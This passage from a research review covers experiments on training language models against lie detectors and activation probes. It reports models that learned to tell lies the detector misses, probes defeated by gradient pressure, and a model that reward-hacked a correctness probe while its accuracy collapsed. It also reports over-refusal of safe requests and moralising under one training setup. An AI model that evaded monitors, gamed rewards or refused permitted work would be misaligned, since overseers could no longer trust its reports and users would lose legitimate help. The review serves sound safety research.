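The same calculation doesn't apply to deception. Confidence and safety go together in refusals because developers deliberately trained models to refuse. Nothing comparable ensures that a model's confident statements are honest, and Asad and colleagues found models that were confident in false answers. Rewarding low entropy here could reinforce fluent lies. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two general conditions for rewarding a model's own certainty. The model must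 already assign a useful amount of probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the tasks in question. The survey also warns that minimising entropy can eventually produce overconfidence and degrade reasoning, and it recommends evaluating the model by a measure other than its confidence score. A developer who has rewarded low entropy also needs a separate measure to evaluate the gate, since a low entropy reading may now reflect only the reward.

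## Controlled experiment: a lie detector used to label training data

Using a detector only to label training data optimizes against the signal less directly than rewarding a model for low entropy does. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether a model trained this way becomes honest or learns to tell lies the detector misses. Both happened, depending mainly on the detector's true positive rate, the training method and the KL penalty.

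### How the detector shapes the labels

Chat models learn partly from preferences. A labeller picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like that one more likely. A hurried labeller may prefer a plausible lie, and experts who would catch it are too expensive to review every answer. Cundy and Gleave use a lie detector to choose which answers experts review, in a scheme they call SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector). Experts label a small sample, and the developer trains the detector on it. The detector then scores all the other answers, sending those above a threshold to an expert and the rest to a cheap labeller.

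To test the scheme, Cundy and Gleave had commercial language models write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example gives an assistant a role and a set of facts, at least one of them embarrassing. It also includes a user's question and two prepared answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an educational app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant admits the problem in the truthful answer and denies it in the deceptive one.

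The detector is a logistic probe on the middle-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, at the last token of the answer. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to build it, kept another 5% for the final evaluation, and trained the model on the remaining 58,500. The probe's AUROC was 0.993. It caught about 68% of the lies at an FPR of 0.1% and about 91% at an FPR of 1%, but catching more than 99% meant flagging over 10% of the truthful answers.

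No people did the main labelling. Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds of labeller with a formula that assigns 2 points to a lie that the detector misses, 1 point to a truthful answer and −1 to a lie that it catches. If R_t and R_d are the points for the truthful and deceptive answers in a pair, the chance of choosing the truthful one is

exp(R_t) / (exp(R_t) + exp(R_d)).

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth in 73% of pairs, and a detected lie beats it in 12%. The original paper gives 5% for detected lies, but *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up from the same group, gives the correct figure. A truthful answer gets 1 point whether or not the detector flags it, so a false alarm wastes an expert's time but doesn't distort the label.

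Real labellers are less predictable than this and also care about things other than honesty. DolusChat has no measure of how helpful an answer is, so the experiment can't show how much usefulness, if any, the honest models lost.

### Learning from fixed pairs or from new attempts

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. Both began by fine-tuning the model on the chosen answers, which produced the reference model for the KL penalty.

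Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then learns from the fixed pairs. With π for the trained model's probability of an answer, π₀ for the reference model's, y₊ for the chosen answer and y₋ for the rejected one, its basic loss is

−log σ(β · [log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]).

The DPO loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The coefficient β controls how far the model moves from the reference model. DPO uses only the answers already in the dataset, so the model gets no feedback on new kinds of lies.

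GRPO, the method from the last section, learns from the model's own attempts. Mathematics problems come with an answer that a program can check, but honesty doesn't, so Cundy and Gleave first trained a reward model on the same chosen and rejected answers. The language model then wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the quantity to maximise was

R − β · KL,

where R is the reward model's score and KL measures the distance from the reference model.

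The detector plays no part in this step, but the reward model was trained on labels that depended on it. The reward model therefore partly reproduces the detector's judgments, including its failure to catch some lies. GRPO can then find lies that are not in the dataset and that the reward model scores highly.

### Honesty above a certain TPR, evasion below it

Cundy and Gleave varied the threshold used in labelling and measured how often the trained models lied. GPT-4o judged each answer and agreed with human labels in 91 of 100 cases. The table shows results for three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts.

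| Training method | Detector's TPR during labelling | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

For comparison, the original Llama model lied on about 22% of the prompts, often when someone in the prompt was forcing the assistant to lie or when the lie was trivial.

With GRPO, the switch from honesty to deception was abrupt. Models trained with a detector true positive rate (TPR) above 90% were mostly honest, but once the TPR fell below roughly 70 to 75%, more than 85% of answers were deceptive. An appendix puts the switch nearer 60%, so the exact figure is uncertain. Nearly all the lies scored below the labelling threshold, so the models were evading the detector and had not just failed to learn honesty.

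With DPO, deception rose gradually as the TPR fell, and stayed under 25% at realistic TPRs. A model that lied exactly as often as the labels favoured lies would do so at a rate of about

0.73 − 0.61 × TPR,

or 23% at a TPR of 82%. The DPO model in the table lied less than that.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. DPO trains on one pair of responses per prompt, which is enough for the model to learn that labellers often prefer lies but makes it hard to learn which lies the detector misses. GRPO trains on eight scored attempts per prompt. This explanation is plausible, but the two methods also differ in their loss functions and in whether they use a reward model, so the experiment doesn't isolate exploration. A better test would be to run DPO on pairs that the model wrote and the reward model ranked. Methods that learn from a model's own attempts usually produce better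 models, so developers may be unwilling to give them up.

### Why catching a third of the lies was not enough

On the points alone, the GRPO models should have been honest. Suppose the detector caught each lie at random with probability t. A lie would then earn, on average,

2 · (1 − t) − 1 · t = 2 − 3t,

while the truth always earns 1. Lying pays better only if 2 − 3t > 1, which means t < 1/3. At a TPR of 57%, a lie would earn 0.29 on average, well below the reward for the truth. (A reward model that learned only the average preference for lies would favour them below a TPR of about 38%, because it learns from the chosen answers and not from the points.)

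The same formula shows why a developer would want the detector. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and 300 known lies can train a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%. Experts would have to label about 3,000 answers to find those 300 lies, then review about 15,000 flagged answers. If they instead labeled 18,000 answers picked at random, they would catch only 15% of the lies, and the expected reward for lying would be 1.55. (Cundy and Gleave print 1.475, but their formula gives 1.55.) With the detector, the expected reward would be −0.4 if the model doesn't adapt.

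But the model does adapt, because the detector gives the same text the same score every time, so a lie that escapes once will escape again. The TPR is the share of lies in the dataset that the detector catches, while the model's reward depends on u, the share of *its own* lies that the detector would catch. Lying gets more reward on average than telling the truth whenever u is below a third, however high the TPR is. At a TPR of 70%, for example, the detector misses 30% of the lies in the dataset, and the model can shift toward lies of that kind until u falls below a third. If it learns to tell only those lies, each one gets 2 points.

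If the search were perfect, no TPR below 100% would be safe. TPRs above 90% worked because the search was imperfect. One reason it was imperfect is that the reward model had fewer missed lies to learn from. The 58,500 training pairs contain about 17,550 missed lies at a TPR of 70%, 5,850 at 90% and 585 at 99%. A higher TPR also makes it harder to find an escaping lie by chance. If the model wrote eight lies in reply to one prompt and the detector caught each independently, at least one would escape 94% of the time at a TPR of 70%, 57% of the time at 90% and 8% of the time at 99%.

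Cundy and Gleave tested the role of the reward model by training another one directly on the points, so that it could learn which lies the detector had missed. The model trained with this reward model stayed deceptive up to a TPR of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary one. The new reward model identified about 70% of the missed lies at a TPR of 60%, 55% at 70%, 35% at 88%, and almost none as the TPR approached 100%. A safe TPR therefore depends on the reward model, and a developer who improves the reward model may also need a better detector.

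Something else must help make the switch so abrupt. As the TPR fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that this reward model identified rose from 35% to 55%, but deception jumped from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's accuracy alone could explain such a large jump.

### What the KL penalty did

The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a TPR of about 70% and β below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. As β rose, deception fell towards zero. At a TPR of about 90%, changing β made much less difference. With DPO, which Cundy and Gleave tested only at the higher TPR, deception stayed below 10% even at very low β.

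The form of the penalty suggests why the outcome can change so abruptly. For an objective of R − β · KL, the best possible model takes the reference model's odds of giving one kind of answer and multiplies them by

exp(gap/β),

where the gap is how much more reward that kind of answer earns than the alternatives. Suppose the reference model tells evasive lies 1% of the time and the gap is 1 point. The best possible model would tell them 7% of the time if β is 0.5, 60% if β is 0.2, and over 99% if β is 0.1. If β stays at 0.1, widening the gap from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the share from 36% to 80%. So a reward model that gets only slightly better at recognising missed lies could turn a mostly honest model into a mostly deceptive one. Real training stops short of the best possible model, and nobody has measured the gap here, so this is just a possible explanation for the jump.

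A KL penalty also preserves the reference model's behavior, good or bad. It helped here because the reference model was fairly honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared how well the final rate of undetected lies was predicted by the reference model's own rate and by how strongly the reward model preferred such lies to honest answers. In 12 of 14 sets of runs, the two effects did not differ significantly in size.

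Cundy and Gleave question whether companies would accept a penalty this strong, since developers train reasoning models with ever lower values of β. Hollinsworth and colleagues adjusted β during training to keep the KL distance near 0.15, and note that the final training run of Olmo 3, an open model, reached only 0.075. Their limit was therefore not unusually strict for that kind of training, though more aggressive runs may go further.

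### Traces that evasion left behind

Nearly all the lies from the GRPO model trained at a TPR of 57% scored below the labelling threshold. But many of them scored well above the honest answers, so a lower threshold could still have caught many, though with more false alarms. This makes sense because the model gets 2 points for any lie that scores below the threshold, and no more for one that scores even lower.

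A developer could use this by labelling with one threshold and auditing with a lower one. That would be a weak held-out monitor, since both thresholds apply to the same score. It would also work better for a model that lies constantly than for one that lies occasionally. The DPO model's answers also had raised scores, but 85% of them were truthful, so lowering the threshold would have produced many false alarms.

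All these scores came from the frozen-copy arrangement described earlier, in which the probe runs on the original model's activations while that model reads the trained model's answers. They show that the trained model's *text* evaded the detector, but not whether its own activations still revealed the lies. Cundy and Gleave plotted the probe's scores on the trained models' activations, for 100 answers from each of three models, but did not analyse those scores.

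Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this by training a fresh probe on the activations of each trained model, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The rate of undetected lies was the same as with the original probe, within the variation between runs, at every TPR. This gave no sign that training had made lies harder to read from the activations, as expected when no gradient passes through the probe. However, the fresh probe, like the original, seems to have learned from the dataset's lies and may have missed the evasive ones for the same reason. A probe trained on the evasive lies would show whether the activations still contain a usable signal. It would also be useful to test the old probe on the new activations, because a developer who deploys a gate would rather not rebuild it after every round of training.

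### Larger models and a stricter judge

Cundy and Gleave trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and saw no clear trend with size. In theory, size could help or hurt, because a larger model gives a better detector but also a reward model that learns the detector's blind spots from fewer examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the experiment to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. At a labelling TPR of 99%, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest, though they trained the largest only once.

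The detector's 99% detection rate is for the dataset's lies at the labelling threshold, so it isn't directly comparable with the 14% rate. To compare all their models, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as detected only if its score was above 0.999, a threshold at which the original detector caught about 80% of the dataset's lies. The trained models' lies also differed from the dataset's.

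The downward trend is encouraging, but it mainly reflects that larger models lied less to begin with, rather than how well the detector worked. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, often by making things up, and the largest less than 20% of the time. At TPRs of 80% and below, larger reward models did favour undetected lies more strongly, as Cundy and Gleave had feared, but the lower starting rate made up for this. A large model that started out deceptive might do much worse.

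The follow-up also found a more gradual change where Cundy and Gleave had found an abrupt switch, probably because it controlled the KL distance directly and trained the reward models for two passes through the data instead of four. A developer therefore can't treat 70 or 75% as a fixed boundary.

Part of the difference comes from the judge, GPT-4o. Hollinsworth and colleagues rewrote its instructions to make it stricter, then had it grade the same answers under both sets of instructions.

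| Llama-3.1-8B | Deceptive, original instructions | Deceptive, stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| Reference model | 39.0% | 47.0% |
| After training at a TPR of 70% | 57.5% | 74.0% |

For the fully trained model, the original and stricter judge instructions produced different verdicts in 33 cases. A person who didn't know which instructions had produced which verdict agreed with the stricter ones in 28 of them. So the original judge missed more lies as training went on, even though it had played no part in the training. The lies had become harder for both the detector and an independent judge to catch. Cundy and Gleave's own deception rates may be too low for the same reason, and a held-out monitor could also miss more lies as training goes on.

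The two papers report different results for SOLiD-Defer, a version of the scheme that gives every flagged answer −1 point without asking an expert. With 60,000 lies, 60,000 truthful answers, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, this saves 48,600 expert labels, but false alarms now penalize honest answers. Cundy and Gleave saw deception rise again at TPRs above 90%, where false alarms become common, and one model trained at 95% lied far more than the others. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this rise, even in a test where the detector flagged about half of the honest answers. Their later result deserves more weight because Cundy and Gleave describe their own as preliminary.

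### Whether a TPR above 90% is realistic

Cundy and Gleave recommend labelling only with detectors that have a TPR above 90% on the relevant kind of data. This is easy to achieve on DolusChat, because the detector is trained on the same kind of lie it later has to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on two other datasets: MASK, in which prompts pressure a model to lie, and TrueFalseFacts, a set of simple true and false statements. They applied these detectors to DolusChat and report the following FPRs at a TPR of 90%.

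| Detector's training data | Llama, 70 billion parameters | Qwen, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | not tested |

Of 58,500 truthful answers, a detector with an FPR of 0.3% sends about 180 to experts unnecessarily, and one with an FPR of 67% sends about 39,000. The models trained with these detectors were about as honest as before, so the extra false positives only wasted budget. But a developer with no labelled lies from the new data wouldn't know which threshold gives a TPR of 90%, and could easily choose one that catches far fewer lies.

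Lies that a model tells without instruction are a more serious problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues had the Llama models write their own deceptive answers, usually by adding an instruction to deceive. The model with 8 billion parameters told 271 of its 2,979 lies without that instruction, and the one with 70 billion told 122 of its 2,928. The detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but at its working threshold it flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. By the formula above, these lies would earn 1.73 and 1.94 points on average, so a model would score higher by lying than by telling the truth even if it never learned to evade the detector.

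Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle. Several admitted the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so some may hardly be lies. But a cheap labeller is also most likely to accept subtle lies, so a detector that misses them is of little use where it is most needed.

Other work from 2026 supports this. *Did You Lie* compares lies that models were prompted to tell with lies from 13 reasoning models fine-tuned to lie. For detectors based on activations or token probabilities, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the share of harmless cases correctly passed) was 0.81–0.85 on the prompted lies but 0.50–0.65 on the trained ones. At an FPR of 10%, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 means a TPR of 40%, barely above the point where lying is advantageous even under random detection.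 In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open models had told in their own words. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, these detectors hardly did better than a language model prompted to spot lies, and larger prompted models often beat them.

Some spontaneous lies are easier to catch. Cundy and Gleave cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), whose linear probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers at an FPR of 1%. The test scenarios included insider trading, where the model hid its reasons without being told to lie. But a high TPR on one kind of lie doesn't guarantee a high TPR on another, so a developer has to measure it on the lies that the model in training tells. That requires a representative sample, including lies that existing detectors miss. The surest way to get such a sample is to have experts read many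 answers that no detector has flagged.

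## Controlled experiments: probes used directly as training targets

In the lie-detector experiments, the probe affected training only through the labels. Other researchers have used a probe's score directly, as the reward or as a term in the loss. Whether the probe still works after training seems to depend mostly on whether gradients pass through it. The model's improvement depends more on whether good behaviour is easier to learn than fooling the probe.

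### Rewarding a model for revising its own claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, to hallucinate less. The roughly 20,000 prompts asked for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. A typical answer contains more than 60 factual claims, so having a stronger model check them all throughout training would be very expensive. Goodfire instead paid for checks once, to build a dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, checked about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers and found 23% of them unsupported. It also graded Gemma's attempts to revise the unsupported claims. Goodfire then trained four probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's judgments.

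The system works in four steps:

1. A localisation probe marks which words of an answer form a factual claim.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination, and flags it if the estimate is at least 0.7.
3. Gemma sees the flagged claim in a separate context, chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage that does so.
4. A reward probe estimates the probability that the passage resolved the error. Corrections and retractions each have their own reward probe.

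The localisation and classification probes together form a gate, and the revision is the intervention it triggers. During training, Gemma wrote 32 revisions of each flagged claim, and the training reinforced those with above-average rewards. The reward came mainly from the reward probes. A frozen copy of Gemma also judged the text of each revision, and the reward dropped to 0 if the revision was too vague and to −0.2 if it was unreadable. These penalties blocked some easy ways of scoring well on the probes without resolving anything. Retracting a claim is easier than finding the right fact, so a retraction could receive at most 65% as much reward as a correction.

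All four probes read the frozen copy's activations during training. Goodfire also used a KL penalty, but replaced its reference model with the current model after 192 of the 360 steps, so the penalty slowed Gemma's drift without tying it to its original state. Grading the first 300 steps with the probes cost about $3,800, and Goodfire estimates that grading them with Gemini would have cost about $344,000.

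### Where the 58% came from

On 999 test prompts, the whole system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The table splits this reduction into its three parts, averaged over three random seeds.

| | Hallucinations per answer | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, no revisions inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
| Revisions inserted while the model writes | 9.6 | 35 |
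| Leaving out errors that the revisions resolved | 7.4 | 13 |

The trained model alone therefore accounts for only 10 of the 58 points. The largest part comes from inserting each revision into the answer and letting Gemma continue from there. Gemma then makes fewer errors in the rest of the text, partly because it no longer builds on the original mistake. Inserting the untrained model's revisions reduced errors by 24.9 points through the same effect, according to Goodfire's summary. Including the errors that the revisions themselves resolved, the untrained system's total reduction was about 31%, so more than half of the 58% required no training against a probe.

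The 10-point change is still the best evidence that training changed Gemma's behaviour and not just its scores. Training rewarded only revisions, but first drafts improved too. The number of claims per answer stayed at about 63, so the improvement didn't come from making fewer claims. In blind comparisons of the two models' answers, Gemini chose the trained model's 50.9% of the time, so quality didn't drop noticeably.

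However, Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes. If Gemma had learned to write falsehoods that Gemini marks as true, they would have counted as progress in this evaluation. Goodfire checked more than 500 of Gemini's verdicts by hand, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

The last 13 points are a net figure. Revisions resolved about 3.1 hallucinations per answer, but they also withdrew or altered about 0.9 correct claims that the gate had wrongly flagged. Before training, Gemma kept between 29% and 44% of such claims. Afterwards it kept almost none, because it had learned to alter or withdraw any claim the gate flagged. It probably learned this because the reward probes covered only corrections and retractions.

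Every false alarm now means losing a correct claim, whereas before training Gemma still kept a good share of the correct claims that were wrongly flagged. A gate threshold based on how often false alarms led to losses before training would therefore be too low, even if the probes were exactly as accurate as before.

### Whether the probes still worked

The localisation and classification probes were used to select which claims Gemma had to revise, but they were never training targets, because Gemma received no reward for avoiding a flag. On Gemma's ordinary answers, the probes caught 62% of hallucinations before training and 61% afterwards, with 1.2 and 1.3 false alarms per answer respectively. The post-training figures come from running the probes on the trained model's own activations, so training did little to degrade the probes.

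The probes weren't very good detectors to begin with, though. Their recall (TPR) was 0.61 on the trained model's ordinary answers and 0.56 with revisions inserted, so about four in ten hallucinations never triggered a revision. The classification probe's AUROC of 0.94 looks better because Goodfire measured it on claims Gemini had already marked out. In use, the localisation probe has to find the claims first, and its errors add to the classification probe's.

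Training on the reward probes' scores could have made the probes unreliable, so Goodfire tested whether they still worked on the trained model's activations. Gemma wrote 32 revisions of each flagged claim. The system took the most common choice among keeping, retracting and correcting, then used the reward probe to select the best revision of that kind. The selected revisions resolved 55.5% of the correctly flagged errors when the probes ran on the frozen copy's activations, and 55.3% when they ran on the trained model's. Goodfire concludes that a developer can discard the frozen copy after training and run the probes on the trained model alone.

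This test couldn't have revealed much damage to the probes. A single revision from the trained model already succeeded in about 52% of cases, so picking the best of 32 added only about three points. Even a probe that had become useless might have lowered the success rate only slightly. Measuring the reward probes' AUROC on the trained model's activations would be more sensitive.

It would still be surprising if the activations had changed much, because no gradient passed through the probes and Gemma's own activations didn't affect its reward. Goodfire's explanation is that revising claims was easier to learn than evading the probes. The paper says further optimisation could change this, and Goodfire's summary calls the result "only a first data point".

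### Two ways to train against a toxicity probe

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared fine-tuning that uses a probe only for labels with fine-tuning that passes gradients through the probe. Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, replied to toxic comments from online discussions. A text classifier labelled the replies, and Wehner and Fritz trained each probe on the activations from 500 of them.

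For the labelling route, the model wrote five replies to each comment. Wehner and Fritz then trained it with DPO, using the reply that the probe rated least toxic as the chosen answer and the one it rated most toxic as the rejected answer. For the gradient route, they trained the model to predict the toxic comments themselves and added a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty was the probability of toxicity that the probe computed from the average activation vector, with a weight of 1. They wanted to let a model learn from unfiltered text without picking up its tone.

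The original model gave toxic replies to 22% or 23% of the test comments. The table shows the results after training. The last three columns give the AUROC of the probes used in training, of probes that Wehner and Fritz held out, and of new probes trained on the final model.

| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked by the text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
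| Pairs ranked by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Pairs ranked by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Ranking pairs with a probe reduced toxicity, and the probes still worked well afterwards. Putting the probe in the loss lowered its AUROC from 0.974 to 0.942, and a new probe did better than the old one, which suggests some evasion. But the penalty hardly changed the model's behaviour. The fall from 38% to 35% is three replies out of 100, which could easily be chance, so we can learn little from this experiment about how a probe stands up to gradients.

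Oddly, training on the text classifier's rankings damaged the probes more than training on a probe's own rankings did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model to match a probe's rankings encourages it to keep the features that the probe uses. This is possible, but I would want to see the result repeated first, because they ran each condition once and describe the results as noisy. A new probe should normally do at least as well as an old one, but here the new probe scored 0.770 and the old one 0.866. The model also gave toxic replies only 11% of the time, which left few toxic examples for training the new probe.

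Ensembles of probes gave no consistent benefit, although the ten probes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 between their weights and might be expected to be harder to evade together. With ranked pairs, using ten probes instead of one raised the AUROC of the held-out probes from 0.938 to 0.994. With probes in the loss, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.947 to 0.943. Even the larger difference may be noise. If Wehner and Fritz measured it on the same 100 test replies, of which about 14 were toxic, the standard error on 0.938 is about 0.045. They conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary when a developer can train new probes afterwards.

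### What a new probe can and cannot show

If a new linear probe works after training, the activations still contain the information in an easily readable form. This rules out the worst outcome, in which no probe can recover it, but a gate built on the old probe may no longer work.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, measured both. In one experiment, the open model Qwen3.5-9B had to combine numbers to reach a target and could cheat by opening a forbidden file. The researchers subtracted a probe's score for cheating from the reward and compared several ways of computing that score. When gradients also passed through the probe, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 within 150 updates. When the score affected only the reward, the original probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.87 to 0.90. New probes reached 0.97 to 0.98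 in every case.

At a false positive rate of 10%, a gate with a balanced accuracy of 0.57 catches 24% of the bad cases, while one with a balanced accuracy of 0.88 catches 86%. A developer who tested only new probes would see no difference between the two models.

A second experiment, on harmful requests, gave a similar result in two other models. Passing gradients through the probe lowered its AUROC from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, while using the same probe only as a reward left it at 0.84 to 0.86. In one model, 400 updates with gradients through the probe lowered the original probe's AUROC to 0.30, so it usually scored a harmful answer as safer than a harmless one. New probes still reached at least 0.83. Fel and colleagues used only one seed for the harmfulness experiments, compared with three for the file experiment.

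Some risk remains even without the gradients. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found across ten seeds that an ordinary reward penalty was enough to shift a model's representations away from a probe.

A frozen copy protects the activations better than it protects the text. In the harmfulness experiment, a reward from a frozen copy cut the harmfulness score from about 0.70 to 0.01 in both models, but the models also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests. With longer training, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals. The probe's scores stayed low throughout, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought training was still going well.

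*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests retraining the probe as the model trains, with gradients passing through the probe. When the probes stayed fixed, the loss fell to zero but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Harmful compliance fell substantially when the probes were updated after every step. In a separate test of honesty under pressure, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe.

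New linear probes trained on the resulting models reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values before training. Nanda's fear that repeated retraining would make activations unreadable did not come true in these runs. But Fel and colleagues found that the same method degraded the original harmfulness probe, whether or not they updated the probe used in training. A developer who trains this way would have to replace the gate's probe as well as its threshold.

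Replacing a probe requires labels, which may limit how much retraining can recover. A text classifier can label toxic replies, so a new toxicity probe can always be trained, but nobody has a comparable classifier for deception. Labelled lies from before the training are easier to get, but a new probe trained on them may miss the trained model's own lies, as with the fresh probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues. The tests by Fel and colleagues have the same weakness, because the trained models processed old text, written by the original model or taken from a dataset.

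A working probe also doesn't prove that the model has improved. Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their ranked pairs removed toxic reasoning or only toxic output. This matters less for toxicity, where the output is most of the concern, than for deception, where the training's success would depend on which was removed.

### A correctness probe that failed as a reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) reports a much worse outcome. It is a student project for a Stanford course and deserves less weight than the other experiments. It covers one kind of arithmetic puzzle and one training algorithm, and the failure comes from two runs of a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. But a program can check every answer exactly, so there is little doubt about what happened in those runs.

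The puzzle is to combine three or four numbers into an equation that reaches a target. The students first trained the model with the usual rewards from the checking program. They then trained a linear probe on activations from the end of the model's reasoning to predict whether its answer would be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.98, higher than that of almost any deception probe. When they used the probe to pick the best of 16 finished answers, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%.

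Then they made the probe's score the only reward and trained for another 100 steps. The checker kept running but did not affect the training.

| Step | Average probe score | Average checker score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

The checker's score fell by 25 percentage points while the probe's score rose almost to its maximum. The checker's score isn't quite the accuracy, because a wrong answer in the right format gets 0.1. On separate test problems, the accuracy of the model's first answer fell from 55.0% to 23.6%.

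Light selection by the probe's score helped and heavy optimisation did harm, as Goodhart's law predicts. In the probe's training data, right answers tended to have a certain style, and the probe had learned to detect that style. In the second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, every response had the style by the end of training, compared with 15% after ordinary training. The correlation between the probe's score and correctness was 0.03 instead of 0.32.

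Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the failure to the model's "gradient access" to the probe. This is misleading, because the probe's score served only as a reward and no gradient passed through the probe. They describe the copy of the model that computed the score as frozen, but they reloaded it from the latest version of the trained model in each round, so its activations could drift too. A truly frozen copy might have limited the damage but would hardly have prevented it, because the style that raised the score was in the text.

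Multiplying the probe's score by the checker's score prevented the collapse. A wrong answer then gets a reward of at most 0.1, whatever its probe score, while a right answer with a probe score of 0.5 gets 0.5. After 100 steps, this model's first answers were right 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for a model trained on the checker alone, though the difference may be due to chance. This method works only where a reliable checker exists, and in that case the probe is hardly needed as a reward.

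### Why the outcomes differed

| Experiment | Route of pressure | Amount of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Reward from a frozen copy | 360 steps, 32,768 revisions per step | Fewer hallucinations; probes still useful |
| Wehner and Fritz, ranked pairs | Labels | About 7,000 pairs | Less toxicity; probes still accurate |
| Wehner and Fritz, probe in the loss | Gradients through the probe | 10,000 comments, one pass | Little change in toxicity; slightly weaker training probes |
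| Yeung and Ramaswamy | Reward from a copy that they kept updating | 100 steps, batch size 128 | High probe scores; accuracy collapsed |

How directly the training pressure was applied cannot explain the whole pattern, because the student project applied it less directly than the gradient penalty on toxicity did, yet failed far more badly. The amount of training doesn't explain it either, since Goodfire's run had more than three times as many steps as the student project and batches 256 times as large. The students used a learning rate ten times as high and a KL penalty with a twentieth of the weight, so their model could change faster and with less restraint. Nobody has varied these settings one at a time for the same probe and task, so this comparison doesn't establish a safe limit for any of them.

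The difficulty of learning the wanted behaviour explains more. Before any training, Gemma retracted only 13% of its unsupported claims when asked to review them, but 69% of those retractions were sound. It could raise its reward a lot by retracting more often with the same accuracy. The toxicity model was in a similar position, since more than three quarters of its replies were harmless from the start. By contrast, the small Qwen model had to get better at arithmetic to raise its correctness-probe score without fooling the probe.

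The second student run shows this most clearly. It started from a model that got 29.0% of first answers right. Training the same model for 100 steps with rewards from the checker had raised that to 55.0%, so it was able to learn the arithmetic. With rewards from the probe, it ended at 7.3%. Within 20 steps, the probe's score had risen from 0.47 to 0.86 while the checker's had fallen from 0.30 to 0.19. The model could have improved by learning the arithmetic, but it was quicker to learn how to raise the probe's score without getting more answers right.

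Goodfire's result meets Nanda's condition that breaking the safeguard be harder than learning the acceptable behaviour, but in a fairly easy case. It is little evidence of how a reward for honesty would work on a model that earns task reward by deceiving and would lose some of it by admitting the truth.

Giving the model an easy honest way to earn the reward doesn't necessarily keep the probe accurate. In the experiment with the forbidden file, Qwen3.5-9B could also earn the full reward by noticing a pattern in the permitted information. Every version of the probe penalty almost eliminated the cheating, and honest solutions rose to at least 96%. But in the versions where gradients passed through the probe, the probe still lost nearly all its accuracy, so the gate would have been useless if the model had later stopped behaving well.

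To find out which is easier, developers could start with a short run and have experts or a slow, reliable checker grade a sample of outputs every few steps. In the main student run, the probe and the checker roughly agreed until step 30 but clearly differed by step 40. Without the checker, the students would have seen only the probe's score, which climbed steadily to 0.99.

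## Experiments on whether models can sense and control their internal states

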